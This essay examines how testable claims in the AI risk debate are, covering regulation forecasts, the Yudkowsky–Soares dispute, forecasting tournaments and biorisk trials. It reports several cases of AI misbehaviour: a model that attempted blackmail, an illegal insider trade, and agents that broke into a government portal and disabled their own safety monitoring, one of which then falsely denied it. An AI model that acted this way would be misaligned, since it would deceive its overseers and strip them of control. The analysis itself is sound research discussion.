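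Another common forecast is that rules would let China take the lead in AI. To make it testable, an opponent of a rule has to say how far ahead American companies are and how much the rule would slow them down. If they are six months ahead and both countries' companies would otherwise advance at the same speed, a rule that slowed American progress by 5% would erase the lead in ten years, and one that slowed it by 25% would erase it in two. A single two-week delay for testing would shorten the lead by two weeks if research then continued at its usual pace. The forecast may therefore be right about a ban and wrong about a reporting requirement.

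Claims that rules will damage innovation need as much detail as claims about AI risk. Developers can estimate how many employees they would need to comply, and economists can study what happened after similar rules elsewhere. This evidence is better than any available on whether AI will cause extinction, so it is fair to trust a modest forecast of compliance costs more than a precise probability of extinction. It gives no similar reason to trust claims that a rule would prevent some future cure or decide which country dominates the century.

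### Tobacco, and the opposite accusation

Casper and colleagues argue that demands for more evidence about AI resemble those that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess the origin of three quotations about insufficient evidence. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. They also complain that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom consulted after his veto, was one of the five. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

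The resemblance to the tobacco companies' demands is a good reason to check who is asking for proof, but, as in the climate debate, it does not prove bad faith. Tobacco companies were wrong to demand more proof because large studies of patients had already linked smoking to lung cancer. There is no comparable evidence for AI catastrophe, so asking for more is more reasonable now than it was for tobacco in 1965. It is less reasonable if the person asking also opposes easy ways of getting evidence, such as the incident reports that Casper and colleagues would require.

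AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, has published the opposite accusation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) describes how tobacco executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about extinction to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. As evidence, he notes that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then did not observe it. He also says that the president of the European Commission adopted the industry's language about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

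That sequence could have been a deliberate distraction, but the executives could also have been worried and unwilling to stop alone. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as concerned. In a 2024 survey he cites, over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Companies are therefore unlikely to have invented the fear, though they may still exploit it. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people in AI companies who warn of extinction are sincere, but does not think their sincerity is a reason to believe them.

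Both sides also have financial backing. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) reports that industry insiders are promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, but admits that many groups spreading those warnings are well funded too.

A motive can make testimony worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a company would warn of extinction 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. By Bayes's rule, its warning should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger. That is a reason to ignore the company and look for other evidence. The same is true of an investor who would call the danger unscientific in either case.

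An accusation about motives can become untestable. If critics treat a company's reassurances as evidence that it wants to avoid regulation, and its warnings as evidence that it wants to distract regulators, nothing the company says could count against the accusation. Critics could test the accusation by naming in advance what a sincere company would do, such as supporting a binding rule that would cost it more than its rivals, and then checking the company's lobbying records.

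## Warnings of AI catastrophe that resist testing

Supporters of AI regulation make untestable claims too. The best-known accusation of this came in November 2025, when Barnett and colleagues argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes such claims. Their essay begins by noting that critics think their own company's work on automating jobs will destroy the world, which gives them an interest in the book being wrong.

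### The charge against the book

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers do not get what they train for. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented contraception. Developers train an AI model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this process will produce strange goals that coincide with helpfulness only for now. They argue that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

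Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to predict something about existing AI systems, and they say it doesn't. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a murderous superintelligence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares play down the good behaviour of systems that millions of people use every day, but count the bad behaviour of a few as evidence. They also say that the two did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make them act friendly, and afterwards claimed that their theory had been compatible with both.

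Barnett and colleagues also dispute the theory itself. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They therefore think training is more like upbringing than evolution, and upbringing is fairly predictable. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. One reader objected that developers can change every number in the network but do not know what values to choose, so they pick a simple measure of success and see what works. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by training a model towards one goal and checking what it pursues in unfamiliar situations.

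### Friendly behaviour as evidence

The book's online supplement includes a page called *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* The page lists six worrying cases, such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that schemed and attempted blackmail, and says a theory of "alien drives" predicts them. It gives friendly conversation little weight as evidence, because developers kept training the models until they talked that way.

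Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be generous or may be planning to poison the office, and without specific evidence of a plot we assume generosity. But the cookies are also weak evidence of generosity. We trust the coworker mainly because we already know that very few people poison their colleagues, and nobody has a comparable record to start from for AI systems more capable than people.

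Since an observation and its opposite cannot both support a claim, Yudkowsky and Soares must count friendliness as evidence against their theory, though the evidence may be weak. They suggest looking instead at how systems behave in unusual situations. Suppose a reader considers two views equally likely: that AI systems have alien drives, and that they are well-meaning but unreliable. The reader thinks incidents like the six had a 95% chance of appearing by now on the first view and 60% on the second. After seeing them, the reader should be 61% sure of alien drives. If none had appeared, that figure should have fallen to 11%.

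On these numbers, the incidents support the theory only modestly, but their absence would have been strong evidence against it. The supplement does not specify what record would have counted against the theory, so this part of the charge still holds.

The two sides also compare the theory with different rivals. The supplement compares it with the idea that "it's easy to make AIs nice", and the incidents are evidence against that idea. Barnett and colleagues compare it with a theory of human drives, and point out that humans also scheme and express antisemitism. Both comparisons could be right. S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay passage by passage, answers that few humans share the fascination with spirals that some chatbots developed. S.K. adds that human drives would not be reassuring anyway, because human atrocities have been so hard to prevent.

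### Only one attempt

Barnett and colleagues say the theory most naturally predicts that AI systems will plot to kill everyone, yet people rarely if ever catch one doing so. S.K. replies that no existing system could take over or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying.

This reply depends on the book's main argument about testing, which describes a gap between two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from correcting it. In the second, it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try". No earlier test can give a system a real opportunity to take over, and a capable system might recognise a fake one. The supplement adds that lessons from current models may not apply to later ones, especially if AI systems begin to redesign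 themselves.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. Developers have already made language models much more obedient this way, from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress with an analogy in which people enslave young dragons and are burned when the dragons mature, however slowly they grow. As Barnett and colleagues say, dragons are imaginary, so the analogy is poor evidence about AI.

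Gradual progress helps only if signs of danger in a system would be detected along the way. A dangerous system with a 20% chance of being detected at each of ten stages has an 11% chance of reaching the end undetected, but if the chance at each stage is only 2%, that figure rises to 82%. The two sides could therefore narrow their disagreement by measuring how often auditors find hidden goals that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, although goals that arise without deliberate training may be harder to find.

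The argument that there is only one attempt does not depend on the rest of the book. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the book's inference that alien motives in AI would lead to doom. He still agrees that it is a challenge to make an AI's motives work safely in new situations on the first try that matters.

However, if current systems are weak evidence about future ones, then the six incidents are also weak evidence for the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably answer that failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. But it would be a selective demand to dismiss good results entirely because future systems will differ, while relying on bad results from the same systems.

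### Are both sides equally unfalsifiable?

Barnett had earlier made a similar complaint on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays. The complaint led to a dispute about what "unfalsifiable" means.

One side argued that we can only test a theory against a rival. If the theory that AI will cause a catastrophe and the theory that it will turn out well predict the same events until it is too late, no evidence before then can favour either, so they are equally unfalsifiable. It would then be a mistake to reject the first as unfalsifiable and believe the second.

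The other side replied, much as Popper had argued, that a claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. Jesus's return tomorrow would refute "Jesus will not come again", but his absence tomorrow would not refute "Jesus will come again". Similarly, the theory that the sky is green is easier to refute than the theory that it may or may not be green.

The first side has a point about what evidence could tell the claims apart, and the second has a point about their logical form. The point about evidence matters more for a legislator who must vote before the outcome, but it does not make the theories equally likely, because one may have better arguments behind it.

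It is also unclear whether the theories make the same predictions. Critics on LessWrong observed that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also predict where the asteroid will appear in the sky before it hits. Defenders answered that we can be sure a top chess program will beat us without being able to predict its moves. But we are sure because the program has already beaten so many people. The example shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, but it doesn't show that this is true of AI.

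The defenders cited one successful prediction, that AI would become very powerful. Many people who rejected that prediction at the time now accept it and call only the prediction of doom unfalsifiable. It is fair to criticize them for this, but the successful prediction was about what AI can do, not whether it will kill anyone.

Some people also credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI systems would find unintended ways to score well. Another reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers had already seen this in 1998, when a simulated cyclist rode in circles because they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Because the problem was common knowledge in the field, his prediction is only weak evidence for his theory over its rivals.

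### Near certainty, and guesses on both sides

Yudkowsky has become much more confident over time that AI will bring doom. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, reports that Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. By 2022 he was publicly describing doom as practically certain.

This change is hard to reconcile with a theory that makes no predictions. Someone who reasons consistently and gives a claim a 50% chance can have at most about a 50.5% chance of later reaching 99%, because 0.505 × 99% is already 50%. Yudkowsky must have had almost an even chance of ending up lower, so he ought to be able to say what would have reassured him. His defenders say he learned from seeing other people's safety plans fail and from thinking further. Those can be good reasons, but then he should say what kind of plan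 would have lowered his estimate.

Yudkowsky has not always given reasons for his conclusions. In an April 2022 post about "death with dignity", he called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Garfinkel complained in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that this post influenced many readers without offering substantial arguments, though a later post did.

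Reviewers have found the same gap between confidence and evidence in the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by a critic who agrees with about half of the book, says the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* demands extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim. That demand is fair for a claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, but not for the much lower probabilities that would justify many precautions. The review's title is also a confident forecast, so it needs strong evidence too.

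Sceptics also make guesses. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one sceptic estimated a less than 0.001% chance that any person or AI would become more powerful than everyone else combined within ten years. The sceptic noted that Elon Musk's fortune equals only about 0.5% of the value of all listed companies, but admitted that the 0.001% was "just a guess".

The same sceptic offered to bet, but people who predict catastrophe expect money to be worthless if they win. To get around this, a reader suggested that the sceptic pay $1,000 now and get back $2,000, adjusted for investment returns, in 2035 if life goes on as usual. A borrower who would certainly repay should accept only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that money will no longer matter by then, whether because everyone is dead or because AI has made everyone rich. The bet would therefore show whether people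 believe the probabilities they state, though it would not measure the fear of extinction alone.

### Warnings without dates

According to *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, the book says superintelligent AI "will predictably be developed at some point". This prediction has no deadline, so no amount of time without superintelligence could refute it. The claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is easier to test, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. But its supporters need to say beforehand which abilities count as superintelligence, or they could always reply that nobody has built one yet.

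Someone can honestly warn of a danger without giving a date. An engineer, for example, may know that a dam is weak without knowing when it will fail. Such a warning can justify inspections that would be useful whenever the danger comes, but it is not enough to show that a temporary ban must start this year.

Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, accuses forecasters who do give a date of moving it whenever they are wrong, and cites *AI 2027*, whose authors said their timelines were longer than 2027 even when they published it. That mismatch is a good reason to criticise the title. But forecasters should change a date in response to evidence, provided that they record the old date as a miss and reconsider the assumptions behind it.

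### Proof of safety

According to S.K.'s summary, the book calls for countries to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. But if the argument about one attempt is right, no test beforehand could show that they had solved it. The ban would then be permanent unless something other than testing could end it.

A good theory might rule out an AI catastrophe. Physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, even under assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Supporters of a ban on developing superintelligence could say what a similar argument for AI would have to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, as well as strong public support. This demand is more achievable than proof of zero risk,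 because scientists can reach a consensus without such proof.

Testing is still useful for ordinary failures. If a system completes three million independent tasks without a particular failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than once in a million tasks. Popular AI systems handle enough requests to make this practical. But such a record reveals little about situations the tasks didn't include. A regulator should therefore ask for a failure rate under stated conditions rather than proof of harmlessness, which no finite test can provide.

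### Anecdotes of harm

Advocates of AI regulation sometimes accept weaker evidence of harm than they would accept of benefit. The supplement's evidence for its six cases includes official tests, but also one user's blog post about cheating on coding tasks and a secondhand account of a cult that formed around a chatbot. If an AI company offered one patient's recovery as proof that its chatbot improves health, people would rightly demand a clinical trial.

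The difference is partly justified, because a single case can show that something happens, whereas a claim that something is beneficial overall depends on how often it helps and harms people. But a single case cannot show that a problem is common. According to the supplement, the worst behaviour came from an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic found that extreme actions were rare and hard to produce in the final version, though still more common than in earlier models.

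The details of an experiment can also weaken the case it is used to support. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* discusses an experiment in which a model made an illegal insider trade, and concludes that the model was trying to do what its users wanted. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it. This is less reassuring if developers forget to forbid something that matters.

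### Crying wolf

Critics often complain that people have predicted technological disaster before and been wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) mentions Malthus's forecast of overpopulation, the Y2K bug and Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review also accepts that someone who repeatedly predicts disaster can still be right.

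In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He considered deliberate misuse virtually certain and thought it could destroy the planet, but he did not predict extinction by 2010.

| Claim | Stated confidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: advanced nanotechnology by 2010, then catastrophic misuse | The date was a guess, but misuse was virtually certain | The technology did not arrive, so nobody tested the claim about misuse |
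| 2001: Yudkowsky's team would build smarter-than-human AI between 2005 and 2020 | A guess that depended on funding | The team did not build it |
| 2008: a small team with little computing power could suddenly create an AI that improves itself | The scenario he usually pictured | Large companies have led AI progress, with enormous computing power |
| 1990s: computers would fail in 2000 unless programmers fixed the dates | High among programmers for systems left unfixed | Programmers fixed most important systems, and few failed badly |
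| 2019: people might use OpenAI's GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam | A possibility | OpenAI delayed the full model for nine months and found no strong evidence of misuse |

The first two claims did not come true by their predicted dates, and the third now looks wrong about computing power. All three are reasons to give Yudkowsky's confident forecasts less weight. But Garfinkel chose them to illustrate overconfidence and called them cherry-picked, and Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003. One critic replied that other thinkers have cleaner records mostly because they never made big claims. That may be true, but it is a reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, not to adopt his probabilities.

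The warnings about Y2K and GPT-2 were different because they described what might happen without precautions, and people then took precautions. A quiet outcome neither refutes such a warning nor proves that the precautions worked. It helps to look at cases with fewer precautions. Italy prepared late for Y2K and had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But the bug was real, and it caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Outsiders released a copy of the full GPT-2 about three months before OpenAI did, and no wave of misuse followed, so the danger was probably small.

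Critics also treat calls for caution as failed predictions. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but it did not say that the next model would cause a catastrophe. Whether releases without a disaster count against a warning depends on how likely the disaster was supposed to be. If each of ten releases had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them did. With a 50% chance for each release, the odds of that would be only about one in a thousand. People who call for a pause should therefore say how likely they think the harm is, so that others can later judge whether they were cautious or wrong.

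## AI forecasts and risk claims that have been checked

Critics chose Yudkowsky's failed predictions after the outcomes were known. Asking many people the same questions in advance and scoring all their answers is fairer. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 yet, but forecasters can say which earlier events they expect and how much those events would change their minds.

### One tournament for several risks

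In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the near future. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

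Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams, debated and revised their figures. The organisers could not wait to check forecasts for dates after 2030, so for those they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar notes that the people who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

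The table shows each group's median estimates for 2100. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
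| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The expert figures for each risk come from a small number of specialists in that risk (about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens). The organisers asked about catastrophic pathogens only in separate surveys, because they feared that a written discussion might give somebody dangerous ideas. Hadshar's comparison has no estimate for climate change, which the tournament covered through questions about temperature and clean technology.

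The nuclear and pandemic figures, like the AI figures, rest partly on judgment. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that forecasters disagreed about how to read the historical record. Most said that nuclear catastrophes had a historical rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and one team found that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

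Several teams used past epidemics to estimate a 20% to 24% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, largely because they expected modern medicine to help. They may well be right, but their forecast relies on a judgement about how the future will differ from the past. Someone who accepts that judgement but rejects all similar judgements about AI needs a better reason than that pandemics have a historical record.

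The wording of a question can also affect people's estimates of very small probabilities. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that members of the public estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament did not test this.

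### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

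Participants would be making a selective demand if they questioned unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones. But people who honestly thought the danger would come late would produce the same pattern of forecasts. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who were just as hard to persuade.

Who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Another reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The expert medians are therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general believe.

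### Questions meant to divide the two sides

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried group.

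The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason they stayed so far apart. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

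The researchers asked both groups for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. To be useful, a question also needs an uncertain answer. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it does not, she will lower it to 15.7%. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 20% she started with.

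The participants' median answers to some of the questions were:

| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance of yes: worried; sceptics | Worried group's risk estimate: if yes; if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 23% | 1%; 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%; 5% | 2%; 24% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
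| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%; 20% | 20%; 24% | 0.12%; 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%; 10% | 25%; 25% | 0.1%; 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average out the way Alice's do. Participants spent at most ten minutes on most questions. When the researchers asked about copying and evading shutdown in two slightly different forms, the worried group gave a 40% chance in the quick version and 25% in the version that allowed an hour.

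Even so, the answers weaken the complaint that people who fear AI will not say what would change their minds. The worried group said that a solution to alignment would cut their estimate to about 2%, and the sceptics said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would raise theirs tenfold. The worried group's test is weaker than it looks, because they would choose the experts who decide whether a solution works.

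No question came close to settling the argument. For a typical pair of opponents, the best one, about AI systems copying themselves and evading shutdown, would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The change is small partly because a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. A greater chance would imply a higher starting estimate. Another reason is that the sceptics wanted to see real AI systems behaving dangerously, while the worried group gave more weight to theory.

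For each group, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. This makes sense if those people are following the evidence closely, but the question is less useful if they are all waiting for one another to change their minds first.

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave a 40% chance. The sceptics expected that in 2450 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the worried group expected this in 2045.

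Not all the sceptics thought that a low estimate was a reason to do nothing. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This sceptic agreed with the other side about whether to act, despite disagreeing about the probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* may exaggerate the disagreement because it counted only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. This definition excludes an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. One reader of the report, who largely agreed with the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes.

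### How the forecasts turned out

Most of the follow-up questions will be answered in 2030, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions already have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

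By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on clean technology, and they expected faster progress in both. Their success with AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowledge of the field. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical forecaster in either group did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend.

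Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a more recent set of forecasts on 24 October, covering 18 months of AI progress:

| Who made the forecasts | How they erred |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Much too low |
| AI experts | Too low, but closer |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too high |

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most, but he predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Models reached 94% by September.

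The mathematics result is more convincing than the revenue result, because revenue figures depend on how sales are counted. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI's revenue had been $20 billion too high because it counted sales through partners in full.

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. These results give reason to doubt that AI forecasts are always far too cautious.

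Todd's results weaken a common argument against worrying about AI, that people who expect rapid progress are carried away by hype. Company leaders have an obvious interest in predicting rapid progress, which is a reason to check their forecasts, but those forecasts were mostly more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who had less to gain.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The tournament therefore does not support the conclusion that the people who were right about AI progress are also right about the danger.

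The people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-term forecasts, so the results could not favour either side by much. The resolved questions also cover only a few years. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a good record of forecasting ordinary events cannot show that someone is good at judging very rare ones.

In the follow-up, the two groups disagreed mainly about whether powerful AI would lead to catastrophe, and much less about whether it would arrive. Both thought that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. If an existential catastrophe requires AI of this kind, and each group's medians are treated as one person's opinion, then learning for certain that such AI was coming would raise the sceptic's probability of catastrophe only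 from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12/90), and the worried person's from 20% to about 23% (20/88).

Forecasters' estimates of the risk depend partly on how soon advanced AI arrives. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who also answered a later survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they said they would raise this to 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Under the same condition, the experts' figure would rise from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who was badly surprised by AI's performance at the Mathematical Olympiad therefore has good reason to raise their estimate of the danger, perhaps several times over, but not to adopt the experts' figure.

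In 2023, both the sceptics and the worried group thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so they were probably wrong. But by their own figures, this success should leave the sceptics' estimate of the risk at about 0.12%, and it might slightly lower the worried group's.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November he said, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, was more cautious, giving a median date of 2040 for full automation. Neither date is an estimate of how likely AI is to kill anyone.

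### AI help for biology novices

A claim about a specific danger is easier to break into steps than a general one. One common fear is that AI will help an untrained person make and release a dangerous pathogen. For that to happen, an AI system must give accurate enough answers about biology, those answers must help the person in a real laboratory, and the person must then produce and release something that spreads.

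In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. They did not expect this before 2030, but an OpenAI model did it within months. By their estimates, the risk is now five times as high unless safeguards reduce it. They thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and building safeguards into AI models would bring the risk most of the way back down.

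These figures assume that doing well on a test translates into practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the set.

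This weakens the claim that chatbots of that generation could turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist. It is also much better evidence than an anecdote. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience describes getting lost in the results of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The anecdote shows that specialist tools can be hard to use, but not how often a determined person would succeed in using them.

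However, like the Danish mask trial, a trial of this size could miss an important effect. Suppose 5% of novices would finish the tasks unaided and AI doubled that to 10%. With 153 people split evenly between the two groups, researchers would fail to find a significant difference nearly four times in five. The trial also cannot show how much AI helps people who already have some training, or what newer models can do.

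Anyone who cites the trial as proof that AI poses no biological danger is therefore overstating its result. But people who had warned specifically about novices should lower their estimate of the risk from the models it tested, or explain why the result does not count.

Anthropic has not treated the danger as disproved. In September 2026, it treated a newer model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known biological and chemical weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). That does not contradict the trial, because the trial tested older models, but repeating it with current models would test both views more fairly.

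### Agents that misbehave

In the follow-up, the sceptics said they would be more worried if they saw real AI systems behaving dangerously. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the cases were from May or June. In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data.

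Four days later, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on the argument about control. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

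These cases weaken the claim that AI systems deceive people or interfere with oversight only in artificial experiments. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power, because agents that are too persistent in completing a task would behave the same way. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether agents also interfere with monitoring that doesn't obstruct their task. If they never do, excessive persistence becomes the better explanation.

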